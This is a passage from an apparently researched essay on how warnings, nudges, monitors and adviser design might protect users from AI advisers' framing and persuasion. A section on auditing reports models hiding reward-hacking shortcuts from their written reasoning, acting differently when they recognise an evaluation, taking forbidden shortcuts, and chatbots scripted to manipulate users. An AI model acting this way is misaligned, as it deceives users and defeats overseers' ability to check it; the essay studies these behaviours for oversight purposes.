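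Without a warning, the correction reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The reduction was 23 percent smaller among people who first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their political party. It was 28 percent smaller among those who also read about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34 percent abandoned it without a warning, compared with 22 percent after the stronger warning. A milder notice, which mentioned possible bias but no political direction, weakened the correction less than either warning.

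The stronger warning also made people write more and argue more with the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants argued back too, but their chatbot was hiding its purpose and presenting one side. Counterarguing is useful against a chatbot like that but harmful when the adviser is right, and people evidently do it in both cases. The reduction of 28 percent is smaller than Orchinik and Rand's 48 percent, but the two studies used different warnings and topics, so the difference can't show whether people discount good advice less than bad advice.

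LLMimic also reduced persuasion in the ethical situations, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may build general resistance. But they see signs of discernment in how much people paid. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had played the game gave more to the charity than those who hadn't ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the agent that had no cause ($43 against $61). These averages leave out everyone the agent failed to persuade, however, and the money was imaginary.

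The players also rated the hotel agent as more truthful than the other participants did. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that players could recognize ethical persuasion. But the agent was promoting particular hotels, and the researchers' analysis found that it often used biased information and appeals to scarcity. The higher rating could therefore mean that players failed to notice that the agent was steering them, even though fewer of them chose the promoted hotel.

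In Vicente and Matute's medical task, an AI gave both useful and faulty recommendations. Their third experiment included people who classified the samples without the AI. Participants who had the AI's help and a warning still made more errors than those who worked alone. This shows that a warning can reduce the harm from a faulty adviser without making the adviser worth using. The task was easy enough to do unaided, though, so the result doesn't mean that people should refuse help with harder ones.

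None of these experiments tested whether the protection lasted for days or weeks. Vicente and Matute took the AI away after 60 samples and had people classify 25 more alone, but they didn't measure long-term retention. This matters because, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, a chatbot's influence on political opinions can last for weeks, while people may stop paying attention to a warning they see every day. A game might have a longer-lasting effect, as the debiasing games did, but Fan and colleagues tested people only in the same session.

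### From persuasion to framing

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told the AI which conclusion to promote, but an adviser can frame a choice without any such goal. The heart patient's adviser may write "90 percent survive" simply because medical leaflets usually do. It would then be false to warn him that the adviser had instructions to persuade him. He could truthfully be warned that it might be one-sided, but that warning would apply to every answer, so it wouldn't help him pick out the ones that need checking.

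The results probably carry over best to emphasis framing. A chatbot that argues for a policy with carefully chosen facts stresses some considerations and omits others, which is what Orchinik and Rand's warning described. A user who expects this can ask what the other side would say. Equivalency framing gives people less to argue with. The patient has no reason to dispute that 90 percent survive, and he could become very suspicious of his adviser without working out that 10 percent die. The philosophers who knew about framing were still susceptible to it, which is discouraging.

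Framing also resembles the situations where warnings have seemed least effective or been tested least. Like a suggested phrase, a frame influences people by supplying words that they may adopt without noticing. In the hotel scenario, the agent similarly steered people by how it presented the options. But LLMimic's significant result came from all three scenarios combined, so it provides little evidence about the hotel scenario alone.

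A warning can itself be framed. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, 175 students read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, that it was correct 80 percent of the time, or received no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but emphasizing errors did more to stop people from following bad suggestions and adopting the AI's bias. A company required to disclose its AI adviser's accuracy could therefore comply while choosing the less protective wording.

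A warning about equivalency framing, like a framing course, would probably work better if it gave people a specific rule. The patient's screen could tell him to ask how many patients die if they have the operation and how many live if they don't. Researchers could test the warning as they would a course, by checking whether it narrows the gap in choices between people given the survival rate and people given the death rate. They should also check whether the warning puts people off good advice. To do this, they could give another group both rates, the figures for declining surgery and a sound recommendation, and show the warning to only half of them.

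## Have the two approaches been compared directly or combined?

Researchers have rarely tested, for any bias, whether a warning adds anything to a fair description, which requires giving some people the warning, some the description and some both. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments published between 1986 and 2022. Thirty-two tested debiasing, which in this review means training, warnings or feedback. Sixty-two tested choice architecture, such as defaults or clearer layouts. Six combined the two approaches, and none of the 100 compared one with the other.

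Comparing the average results of the two groups of experiments would not fill this gap, because researchers ran them differently. They did 72 percent of the debiasing experiments in a laboratory, compared with 39 percent of the choice architecture experiments. The debiasing samples averaged 232 people, compared with 2,254 for choice architecture. People in a laboratory have little to do but attend to the lesson, which probably makes training look more effective than it would be elsewhere. Fasolo and colleagues also left out experiments in which the best option depended on personal preferences, as it partly does for the heart patient.

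### Conditions for choosing between them

Because the experiments could not show which approach works better, Fasolo and colleagues proposed conditions that might favour each. The table lists the conditions most relevant to advice.

| Condition | Favours debiasing | Favours choice architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the decision | Gathering information and forming a judgment | Comparing options and choosing |
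| Kind of decision | Uncertain, complex, one-off | Predictable, simple, routine |
| Agreement on the best option | Low | High |
| Trust in whoever designs the measure | Low | High |
| People's spare time and attention | Enough to learn | Little |
| How long people stay with the organization | Long | Short |

These are the review's hypotheses, based largely on where researchers have used each approach so far. Training usually comes before a decision because that is when people take courses, so its timing doesn't show that it works better at that stage. The last row depends on choice architecture continuing to work as staff come and go, but none of the experiments measured how long its effects lasted in an organization.

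The conditions conflict for the heart patient. His decision is complex and depends on his own values, which favours teaching him, but he is tired and has an appointment on Thursday, which favours changing the leaflet. The row on staff turnover is the most useful for advice. A hospital that sees him for one operation gains little from giving him a course, whereas someone who consults an AI adviser every day for years has thousands of chances to use what it taught them.

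Agreement on the best option matters less for framing than the table implies. In the review, choice architecture means identifying the better option and making it easier to choose. But an adviser can give both the survival rate and the death rate without knowing which treatment suits the patient. Disagreement about the best option is therefore a good argument against making surgery the default, but a weak one against giving both rates.

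A patient who distrusts his adviser has no more reason to trust a lesson on framing from the same company, although debiasing is supposed to suit people who distrust the designer, because a lesson is more open about its purpose than a default. The training would have to come from someone else, such as a school or a patients' group.

Fasolo and colleagues also suggest using the approaches in sequence: an organization trains some of its members, who then redesign decisions for the rest. For example, a hospital could train the three people who write its leaflets instead of the thousands who read them. This would save effort, but only helps if the training works on the writers.

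### What happens when the measure stops

In theory, a boost should last longer than a nudge. A few trials on topics other than framing have compared the two, and some have used Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test of removing the intervention to see whether its effect lasts.

Van Roekel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving hand hygiene in hospitals*, compared a nudge with a boost in a Dutch hospital. The nudge, itself a form of emphasis framing, was a set of posters in one ward with the slogan "in good hands", which presented hand-washing as a moment of care for the patient instead of a chore. In a second ward, the posters gave infection risks as counts, such as one patient in every twenty catching an infection in hospital. The researchers classed this as a boost because it was meant to improve nurses' understanding of risk. A third ward had no posters. An observer recorded whether nurses cleaned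 their hands when they should have, twice before the posters went up, once afterwards, and again a week later when the posters were gone.

The table shows how often nurses complied, calculated from the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model.

| Ward | First check | Second check | After the posters went up | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 52 percent | 53 percent | 89 percent | 75 percent |
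| Boost | 48 percent | 56 percent | 77 percent | 80 percent |
| No posters | 57 percent | 44 percent | 56 percent | 61 percent |

As the theory predicts, the nudge had the larger immediate effect but then lost more than a third of it, while the boost lost none. Even so, the two wards had similar lasting gains. After the posters were removed, compliance was 22 points higher than at the second check in the nudge ward and 24 points higher in the boost ward. It was also 17 points higher in the ward without posters, which suggests that much of the lasting gain came from something other than the posters.

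The trial had only 348 observations, about 29 for each figure in the table. Each condition was tested on only one ward, so a strict head nurse or a quiet week could explain the differences. Van Roekel and colleagues found the boost's advantage after removal only when they analysed each ward separately, and they advise caution about this result. They also mention an earlier comparison, on flood insurance, in which a boost had less effect than a nudge.

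By contrast, nudges worked better than coaching in an office trial. *Defaults at Work* (2025) tested two default nudges to get people working at standing desks, a coaching programme, and a hybrid intervention. Coaching had no effect at any point. The rate of standing reached 4.9 percent with one nudge, 11.3 percent with the other and 18.8 percent with the hybrid. A week after the intervention ended, these rates had fallen to 3.3, 5.5 and 10.7 percent, still above the starting level in each case. The hybrid's results are a reason to test combinations even when one part seems ineffective alone.

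Food trials have had mixed results on whether a nudge's effect lasts after the nudge ends. In a trial across twelve elementary schools in South Carolina, signs and spoken prompts raised the share of pupils picking the healthy main course by 13 to 35 percent, but the effect disappeared when the prompts stopped. *Effects of a Nudging Cue Targeting Food Choice in a University Cafeteria* describes an earlier canteen study that made vegetarian dishes more visible. Sales rose by 6 percent and were still 4 percent above the starting level after the dishes returned to their original places.

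The longest comparison lasted 29 weeks and measured energy use in student dormitories. Students got either weekly energy-saving tips through stickers on their appliances (the boost), a savings pledge and a chart comparing them with other students (the nudge), or plain information. The boosted students used significantly less electricity than the nudged ones, but neither group differed reliably from the students who got plain information. The analysis included only 65 of the 98 recruits. The boosted students already used less than the nudged ones in the first four weeks, when they had seen few tips, and the researchers had no earlier consumption data, so the groups may have differed from the start. Because the tips continued until the end, the trial can't show what happens when a boost stops.

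It is therefore still unclear whether boosts outlast nudges, and trials this small could easily miss a difference. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomized trials of incentives, nudges and boosts. According to the abstract in RePEc's *nep-nud New Economics Papers* (2025), the average effect after correction for publication bias was only 0.063, and effects varied widely. If that figure is in standard deviations, a trial would need about 4,000 people per group to detect an effect that size.

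The theory may also fit framing better than it fits desks or canteens. Someone who stands at work for a month can form the habit, but a patient who reads complete leaflets for a month gets no practice at finding a missing figure, so there is less reason to expect any protection when he next reads an incomplete one.

### Live alerts about a steering chatbot

The closest test with AI compares ways of helping the user and leaves the adviser's messages unchanged. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the chatbot had instructions to use a dark pattern, a technique that steers users in ways that may not serve them. It might flatter the user, claim human memories, introduce a topic nobody had raised, encourage something harmful, or favour a brand. After each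 such message, the user had to make a choice.

A separate AI model read every message. In two of the five groups, when the model detected a dark pattern, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected technique and asked a question about the message. Some users could dismiss the question, while others had to type a reply before continuing. Two more groups saw no alerts but read a briefing on the five techniques beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The last group had no help. Everyone could click a flag on any message that seemed manipulative.

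| Group | Steered choices that followed the chatbot | Steered messages that users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7 percent | 3.7 percent |
| Briefing | 60.0 percent | 10.0 percent |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3 percent | 10.7 percent |
| Live alert | 53.7 percent | 4.3 percent |
| Live alert and required reply | 63.0 percent | 0.7 percent |

Only the live alert without a required reply reduced compliance significantly, but this does not show that it worked better than the other kinds of help. All four kinds came within 10 points of one another, and with 30 people per group, the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of about 10 points. The briefings probably worked too. Together, the 60 people who read one followed the chatbot 12 points less often than the group without help, with a margin of error of about 8 points, though nobody had planned that comparison.

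The result closest to framing involves a choice between two nearby Paris hotels. The chatbot described one warmly in two or three sentences and the other in a single plain sentence. The first hotel cost more and had lower ratings, which users could check on Google. Half of the people without help (about 15) chose it, compared with 13 percent (about 4) of those who got the dismissable alert. The effect is large, but it comes from one item that the researchers picked out afterwards.

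It is also one of the few items where following the chatbot was clearly a mistake. When the chatbot flattered the user, for example, it then made an ordinary suggestion that could well have been good, so lower compliance there may mean only that users had become suspicious. The monitor gave them reason for suspicion, since it raised about 13 alerts per person over 28 messages, about four of them where the script contained no steering. The measure of compliance left out the unsteered choices, so it can't show whether the alerts also put people off good suggestions. The trip to Paris was also imaginary, so users lost nothing by booking the wrong hotel.

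Eighty percent of all participants flagged no steered messages, including at least half of the users in every group. People who saw live alerts may have thought it pointless to flag a message that an alert had already marked. But they also reported no more manipulation afterwards than people without help, although they followed the chatbot less. In contrast, users flagged claims of human experience more than any other technique, at 14 percent, but still followed 73 percent of the suggestions that came with them.

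Other experiments have found the same gap between recognizing influence and resisting it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite one in which people who recognized that an assistant was steering their shopping often bought the promoted product anyway. Morewedge and colleagues also found this gap when they tested a debiasing game and video. A trial of protection against framing should therefore measure what people choose as well as whether they can spot a frame.

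### An adviser that asks first

A combined design gives the user a task and also changes what the adviser does. In the simplest version, the adviser asks for the user's view before giving its own. The heart patient says what he hopes to gain from treatment, which option he is leaning towards and how sure he is. The adviser records his answers, then presents the figures and a recommendation. Finally, it shows him his earlier answers next to his current ones and asks what changed his mind. If he can point only to the phrase "90 percent survive", he and his doctor can discuss whether the wording swayed him.

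This is a form of cognitive forcing, making people stop and think before they can accept a machine's answer. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that it reduced overreliance on AI more reliably than explanations did. Their tasks were single decisions, and their methods included making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. But in an experiment where 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. They helped least among people with a low need for cognition.

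The required reply in the chatbot experiment is weak evidence against asking first, because users wrote it after the chatbot had steered them. By then they could use the reply to defend the choice they were about to make. They also had to write about a dozen replies in one sitting, which would tire most people. An adviser that asks first avoids the timing problem, and timing seemed to matter in the justification experiments.

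But asking first protects the patient only from the adviser's frame. If he has already read the hospital's leaflet, his first answer will reflect it. Asking first also gives a sycophantic model an opinion to agree with. A developer could avoid this by having the model write its recommendation before it sees the patient's leaning, and by showing him the recommendation only after he has answered. The model would still need to know what he values, so the software would have to pass on "I want to be at home this winter" and withhold "I'm thinking of saying no".

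### An adviser that teaches as it corrects

An adviser can also use each correction as a short lesson. Suppose the patient pastes in a leaflet that gives only the 90 percent survival rate for an operation. The adviser adds that 10 in 100 die and how many would be alive without the operation. It then explains the rule of looking for the other outcome and the other option whenever a description gives only one. The next time he brings a leaflet, it asks him what is missing before filling the gap, and tells him whether he was right. As he improves, it prompts him less. Over a year he would get practice and feedback on real descriptions.

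Asking matters more than explaining, because explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it is wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also summarize five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. This condition is easy to meet for equivalency framing but not for emphasis framing, where the patient would have to research heart surgery to check the adviser's account.

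Another of the earlier studies found that people retained knowledge only when they actively considered an AI's recommendations instead of just accepting them. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023) found that people judged the logic of statements better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation or nothing. Neither study was about framing, but both favour an adviser that leaves some of the reasoning to the user.

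The six combined experiments in the review by Fasolo and colleagues had mixed results. In one, an exercise that helped people work out what they wanted from a home, together with a visual display of their priorities, improved their choice. In the largest, with 9,532 people choosing health insurance, training did not have the desired effect when combined with a better ordering of the plans. Perhaps a good ordering leaves people with little reason to use what they have learned. An adviser that always completes the leaflet could have the same problem, so it should sometimes wait for the patient to try.

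A patient who doesn't notice on the day he signs the consent form that the death rate is missing needs that figure more than he needs a lesson in spotting frames. The adviser could hold back figures only in practice examples or minor decisions, and give them immediately when the stakes are high.

### A separate system that flags frames

The third design leaves the adviser unchanged and adds a monitor supplied by someone else. The monitor checks each message for slanted descriptions and shows the user a short alert with a question, such as "How many patients die?" The user then decides what to do. An adviser that profits from surgery has little reason to point out its own slant, but a patients' group or regulator supplying the monitor does not share that interest.

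Besides the cartoon dog, the evidence comes mostly from systems that check facts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment in which live monitoring helped people tell true statements from false ones without measurably adding to their mental load. But when the monitor was wrong, it could turn people away from accurate information. People also gradually stop noticing repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slows this.

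A monitor might work better if people are briefed first. In five earlier studies with 7,286 people, teaching people about emotional manipulation helped them identify it, but improved their judgment of what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. The chatbot experiment tested briefings and live alerts separately, so it can't show whether a briefing would have made the alerts more effective.

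A monitor can also do harm. It has to read the whole conversation, which for the heart patient includes his diagnosis and his worries about his wife. In the chatbot experiment, people who trusted AI more also tended to follow the steering more, so a company that watched enough conversations could learn whom to target. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that a monitor should run on the user's own device and that outsiders should audit it, since an alert is itself an attempt to influence the user. Their prototype used an openly available model, which makes this possible in principle, but they ran it on their own server.

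Accuracy is the more immediate difficulty. The monitor agreed with the script 92 percent of the time when the researchers were choosing a model, but only about 80 percent during the experiment. Equivalency frames should be easier to detect, because simple software can look for a survival rate with no death rate next to it. That software could run on the patient's phone and would raise few false alarms, but it would miss other kinds of framing, such as a warm description of an overpriced hotel.

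## What changes when the adviser is more capable than the user?

A more capable adviser makes both approaches harder, because trained users still have to notice the frames it chooses, and enforcing a mandate requires someone who can tell whether it complies. The people who chose the overpriced Paris hotel could have checked the chatbot's warm description against Google ratings. The heart patient has no such check if his adviser is better at cardiology than his surgeon and can predict, after months of conversation, which phrases will reassure him. It could still be the best adviser he has ever had, but people who rely on it may get out of practice at judging for themselves, and any slant it has will reach everyone who consults it.

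### Noticing a better reasoner's frames

The warning experiments by Orchinik and Rand allow a rough estimate of how well warnings might protect users from a more persuasive adviser. Unwarned participants' opinions moved by 8.4 points out of 100, and warnings reduced that shift by about 48 percent, to about 4.4 points. If a later adviser were twice as persuasive, it would move an unwarned user by 16.8 points. A warning that still removed 48 percent of the shift would leave about 8.7 points, slightly more than the older adviser moved unwarned users. To keep the shift at 4.4 points, the warning would have to remove 74 percent.

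This example extrapolates from uncertain numbers. The 8.4-point figure has a confidence interval from 0.5 to 16.3, and nobody has tested whether a warning keeps removing the same share of the effect as advisers improve. If it instead removes a fixed number of points, such as the 2.06 Orchinik and Rand found by averaging raw differences, the warned user of the stronger adviser would move by 14.8 points. But people may notice a harder push more easily, and then the warning would work better than the example assumes.

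Whether advisers become twice as persuasive may depend more on what developers train them to do than on their general ability. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model with ten times as much computation added only about 1.6 points to its effect on opinions. At that rate, adding 8.4 points would take roughly 200,000 times as much computation. Training models specifically to persuade increased their effect by up to 51 percent, and telling them how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. If those two gains multiplied, which is only a guess, the effect would almost double without a larger model.

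The most persuasive models worked mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims, and their claims were more often false. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30 percent of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Fact-checkers can catch these errors when a chatbot argues about politics, but fact-checking doesn't help much with framing, because an adviser can choose the frame "90 percent survive" without saying anything false.

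Even if a user can't reason as well as the adviser, though, it might be enough to recognize that the question is contested. The heart patient can't judge whether his adviser interprets a trial of valve surgery correctly, but he can see that its answer gives four reasons to operate and none to wait. He can then ask for the case against surgery or take the question to his doctor. Neither step is harder when the adviser is more capable.

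This reply is most convincing for questions like those Orchinik and Rand used, which usually had reasonable arguments on both sides. Most people already know that the minimum wage is controversial, but fewer patients know whether doctors disagree about operating on a man of 78, and an adviser can make that disagreement harder to see. If the adviser asks, "Would you rather have the operation in March or April?", the patient could think carefully about both months without considering whether to decline. An adviser could also include one weak objection to surgery, which would satisfy a user who checks only that the other side is mentioned. Users who rely on this simple check should still notice when an adviser leaves out the opposing case, but they will often miss misrepresentations of it.

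### Checking an adviser that may recognize the test

A mandate doesn't require the patient to notice anything, but somebody has to check whether the adviser complies. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor could search it for a plan such as "Give only the survival rate, because he is nervous."

An accident at Google shows how training can remove this kind of evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 percent in the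 reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

This was a small run, not part of any production model, and it did not test framing. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write while reasoning. A regulator could make the same mistake through a deliberate policy. If it fined companies whose models wrote "stress the survival rate" in their reasoning, the companies might train their models not to write that, and the models could still stress the survival rate.

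Auditors can also test how an adviser behaves, but it may behave differently if it recognizes the test. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this work that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one of these tests.

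A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but published little about how it affected those choices. Researchers get a better idea of the effect from experiments in which they tell a model about the test, though their results differ.

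*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling an AI agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its performance substantially. Naming the wrong objective had the opposite effect to naming the right one. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is.

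*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. The figure fell to 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same sentence, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The two sets of results may be compatible, because the sentence revealed that the task was a test and also hinted at the test's purpose.

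Auditors should therefore be more concerned that a model will infer a test's purpose than that it will detect the test. The disease problem is a poor choice because it was probably in the training data of any model trained on psychology textbooks. Paired prompts taken from ordinary conversations are less likely to reveal the purpose.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that some models contradicted themselves when asked separately "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. An auditor who read only one of the arguments might have found nothing wrong with it. The rate of these contradictions was as high as 13 percent for some production models but only 0.04 percent for one reasoning model.

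Other AI systems can help check the adviser, even if they are less capable. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model by reading its reasoning. That won't work if the reasoning stops being informative. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is difficult to hide or needs long reasoning. Slanting a description needs very little reasoning, since the adviser only has to choose "survive" over "die". But the slant is in the words the user reads, so the adviser can't hide it from an auditor who has its answers.

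Some framing rules are much easier to enforce than others. An auditor can check whether the death rate appears next to the survival rate without knowing why the adviser wrote either. By contrast, the European ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques may require evidence of purpose, which will be harder to find if models stop writing down their plans.

Emphasis is harder to audit because there is no missing number to look for. Auditors could ask systems from several developers to list the considerations that matter in heart surgery for a 78-year-old man, then check which ones his adviser regularly leaves out. They would miss anything that all the systems omit, so they would also need to ask patients and doctors.

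### Losing practice at judging alone

Even an adviser that passes every audit could leave its users less able to manage without it. One early sign would be that they stop noticing when they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI for advice, which the researchers had made almost always wrong.

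In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions when they had no AI and 6 percent when they could consult one. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The second experiment also measured confidence and accuracy. With no money at stake, people who could consult the AI were correct 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for people who couldn't. Yet their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without the AI.

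Financial incentives helped a little. In a later experiment, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and saw a reminder of this before every question. Those with access to the AI asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers than participants had without the incentives. But they still declined only 8 percent of the questions, while people without the AI declined 41 percent. Results were similar in another experiment that displayed the advice automatically.

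These experiments didn't test participants after the AI advice was removed, so they don't show whether it weakens people's judgment later. The accuracy results also come from advice chosen to be bad. If an adviser is usually right, it would often be sensible for people to decline fewer questions. But a patient who would otherwise have said "I don't know enough to decide" might feel ready to sign the consent form without asking where the survival figures came from.

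There is some evidence of a lasting loss of skill among doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It compares colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, a fall of 6 percentage points with a confidence interval of about 2 to 10.

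The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from noticing a slanted description. But the doctors were experienced, which makes it harder to assume that people with established skills will keep them.

The danger of losing skill is also smaller with framing, because most people were never good at resisting frames. A patient whose adviser completes every leaflet is more likely to miss the chance to develop this skill than to lose it. He could lose more in other areas, such as remembering to ask whom the figures describe or working out what he wants before hearing a recommendation.

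Delegating a skill doesn't necessarily reduce a person's autonomy. Someone who lets an accountant do their taxes is still in charge of their money if they can understand the result, change accountants or take the work back. A patient who lets an adviser interpret survival rates can be equally independent, as long as he could take the task back when he needed to.

To take a decision back, the user needs more than permission. He has to notice that something is wrong, and then either do the task himself or find somebody else who can. The Polish doctors still did some examinations without the AI after it was introduced, because the centres assigned it by date, but their detection rate still fell. A more capable adviser also gives people less reason to practise, because their own attempts look worse beside its answers, so they may lose the ability to make a decision well while they still have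 the right to take it back.

One possible solution is for the adviser to regularly leave some decisions to the user. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested something similar by having an AI withhold its advice from some participants on a random subset of personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves experts then accepted more of the advice they did get, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views. People who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less.

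Silence even made the adviser more influential with self-described experts, who benefited because the advice was sound. But the experiment measured how much advice people accepted, not what they learned, so it doesn't show that silence preserves skill. A better test would give people a few months with an adviser that sometimes waits for their answer, then measure how well they judge without the adviser.

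### When millions of people share an error

If patients read different leaflets, some of their errors would cancel out across the population, because some leaflets would make patients too keen on surgery and others would make them too reluctant. A widely used adviser can prevent much of this cancelling by pushing everyone in the same direction.

The variance of an average shows how. Suppose each person's judgment differs by some number of points from what they would have concluded after a fair description. Call the variance of these errors σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. A ρ of 0 means that one person's error says nothing about another's, and a ρ of 1 means that everybody makes the same error. If the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, the average error of n people has a variance of

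σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The formula comes from averaging the errors of n people. The variance of the summed errors contains n individual variances of σ², plus n(n − 1) terms of ρσ² because people's errors are correlated. Dividing by n² gives the formula. As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ does not change, so adding more people cannot bring the variance below ρσ².

The table shows the typical size of the average error (its standard deviation) if each person's typical error is 10 points.

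| Number of people | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 1.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 points | 1.0 points | 3.2 points |

If people's errors have a correlation (ρ) of just 0.01, the average judgment of a million people is only about as reliable as that of 100 independent people. An adviser could produce that correlation with a slant of about one point in either direction. No single user would notice this slant next to their other errors of about 10 points.

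If the heart patient has an operation he didn't want, it doesn't help him that somebody else wrongly refused one and the two errors cancel out on average. Averages matter more for decisions that people make together, such as elections, or when a health service uses patients' choices to plan how many surgeons to train. Disagreement also gives people a reason to check for mistakes, and a shared adviser may prevent that disagreement from arising.

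However, patients' errors were already somewhat correlated before AI advisers existed, because doctors and leaflets tend to prefer survival wording. Using several AI advisers instead of one would not necessarily fix this. Loss wording mostly pushed the models in the advice study towards caution, so advisers from different companies may be biased in the same direction.

Training can also produce correlated errors. If every school taught the same course on framing, and the course made students too suspicious of any description that mentioned deaths, many of them would make the same mistakes. The table applies to these students just as it does to users of one adviser.

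Errors are probably less correlated among people taught the same curriculum than among people who use the same adviser. Teachers present the same material differently, and students forget parts of it, whereas an adviser can use the same phrase in every conversation. But an adviser's errors are easier to correct. A developer that discovers a slant can change the adviser for everyone in a day, while a school system would have to find and reteach its former students. Which kind of shared error does more harm therefore depends largely on whether anyone is checking for it.

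### Trustworthy and steering advisers

The value of training depends on the kind of adviser the user has. In the table, a trustworthy adviser describes the options fairly and gives sound recommendations, while a steering adviser chooses its descriptions to move people towards a particular conclusion.

| | Untrained user | Trained user |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy adviser | Gets the full benefit of good advice, but may not notice if the adviser changes | Gets most of the benefit, but may reject some good advice |
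| Steering adviser | Usually follows the steering without noticing it | Resists some of the steering, probably less as the adviser improves |

Training helps in the bottom row and can do harm in the top one. Two of the warning experiments give a rough idea of how the benefit compares with the harm. In one, warnings removed 48 percent of a persuasive chatbot's influence. In the other, they removed up to 28 percent of the influence of a chatbot correcting mistaken beliefs.

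Suppose, for illustration, that a single warning had both effects, and that good and bad advice are equally influential and equally important. If q is the chance that the adviser is steering, the warning prevents 0.48q of harm and loses 0.28(1 − q) of benefit. It would therefore be worthwhile only if q were above about 37 percent. If a better persuader halved the warning's protection, that threshold would rise to about 54 percent.

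The numbers come from different topics and different warnings, so the exact thresholds are not reliable. But the calculation shows why people who protect themselves with general suspicion lose a lot when most advice is good. They lose even more as honest advisers improve, because the advice they reject is better.

A patient who has learned a specific rule, such as looking for the death rate, loses only a few seconds if a trustworthy adviser has already supplied that rate, and has no reason to reject the rest of the answer. If the adviser is steering the patient, the same habit may help the patient recover the missing figure.

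A mandate to correct frames applies to advisers rather than users. If auditors can enforce it, fewer people have an adviser that steers them, and untrained users benefit as much as trained ones. If the mandate fails without anyone noticing, people may trust the adviser more than they would have without the rule. Untrained users would then be worst off, because they would be relying on a guarantee that no longer held.

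Some advisers fit neither row. The heart patient's adviser, for example, was honest but used figures from the wrong age group. More capable advisers should make fewer errors like this, but the remaining ones may be harder for their users to find.

### Moral errors that may be hard to reverse

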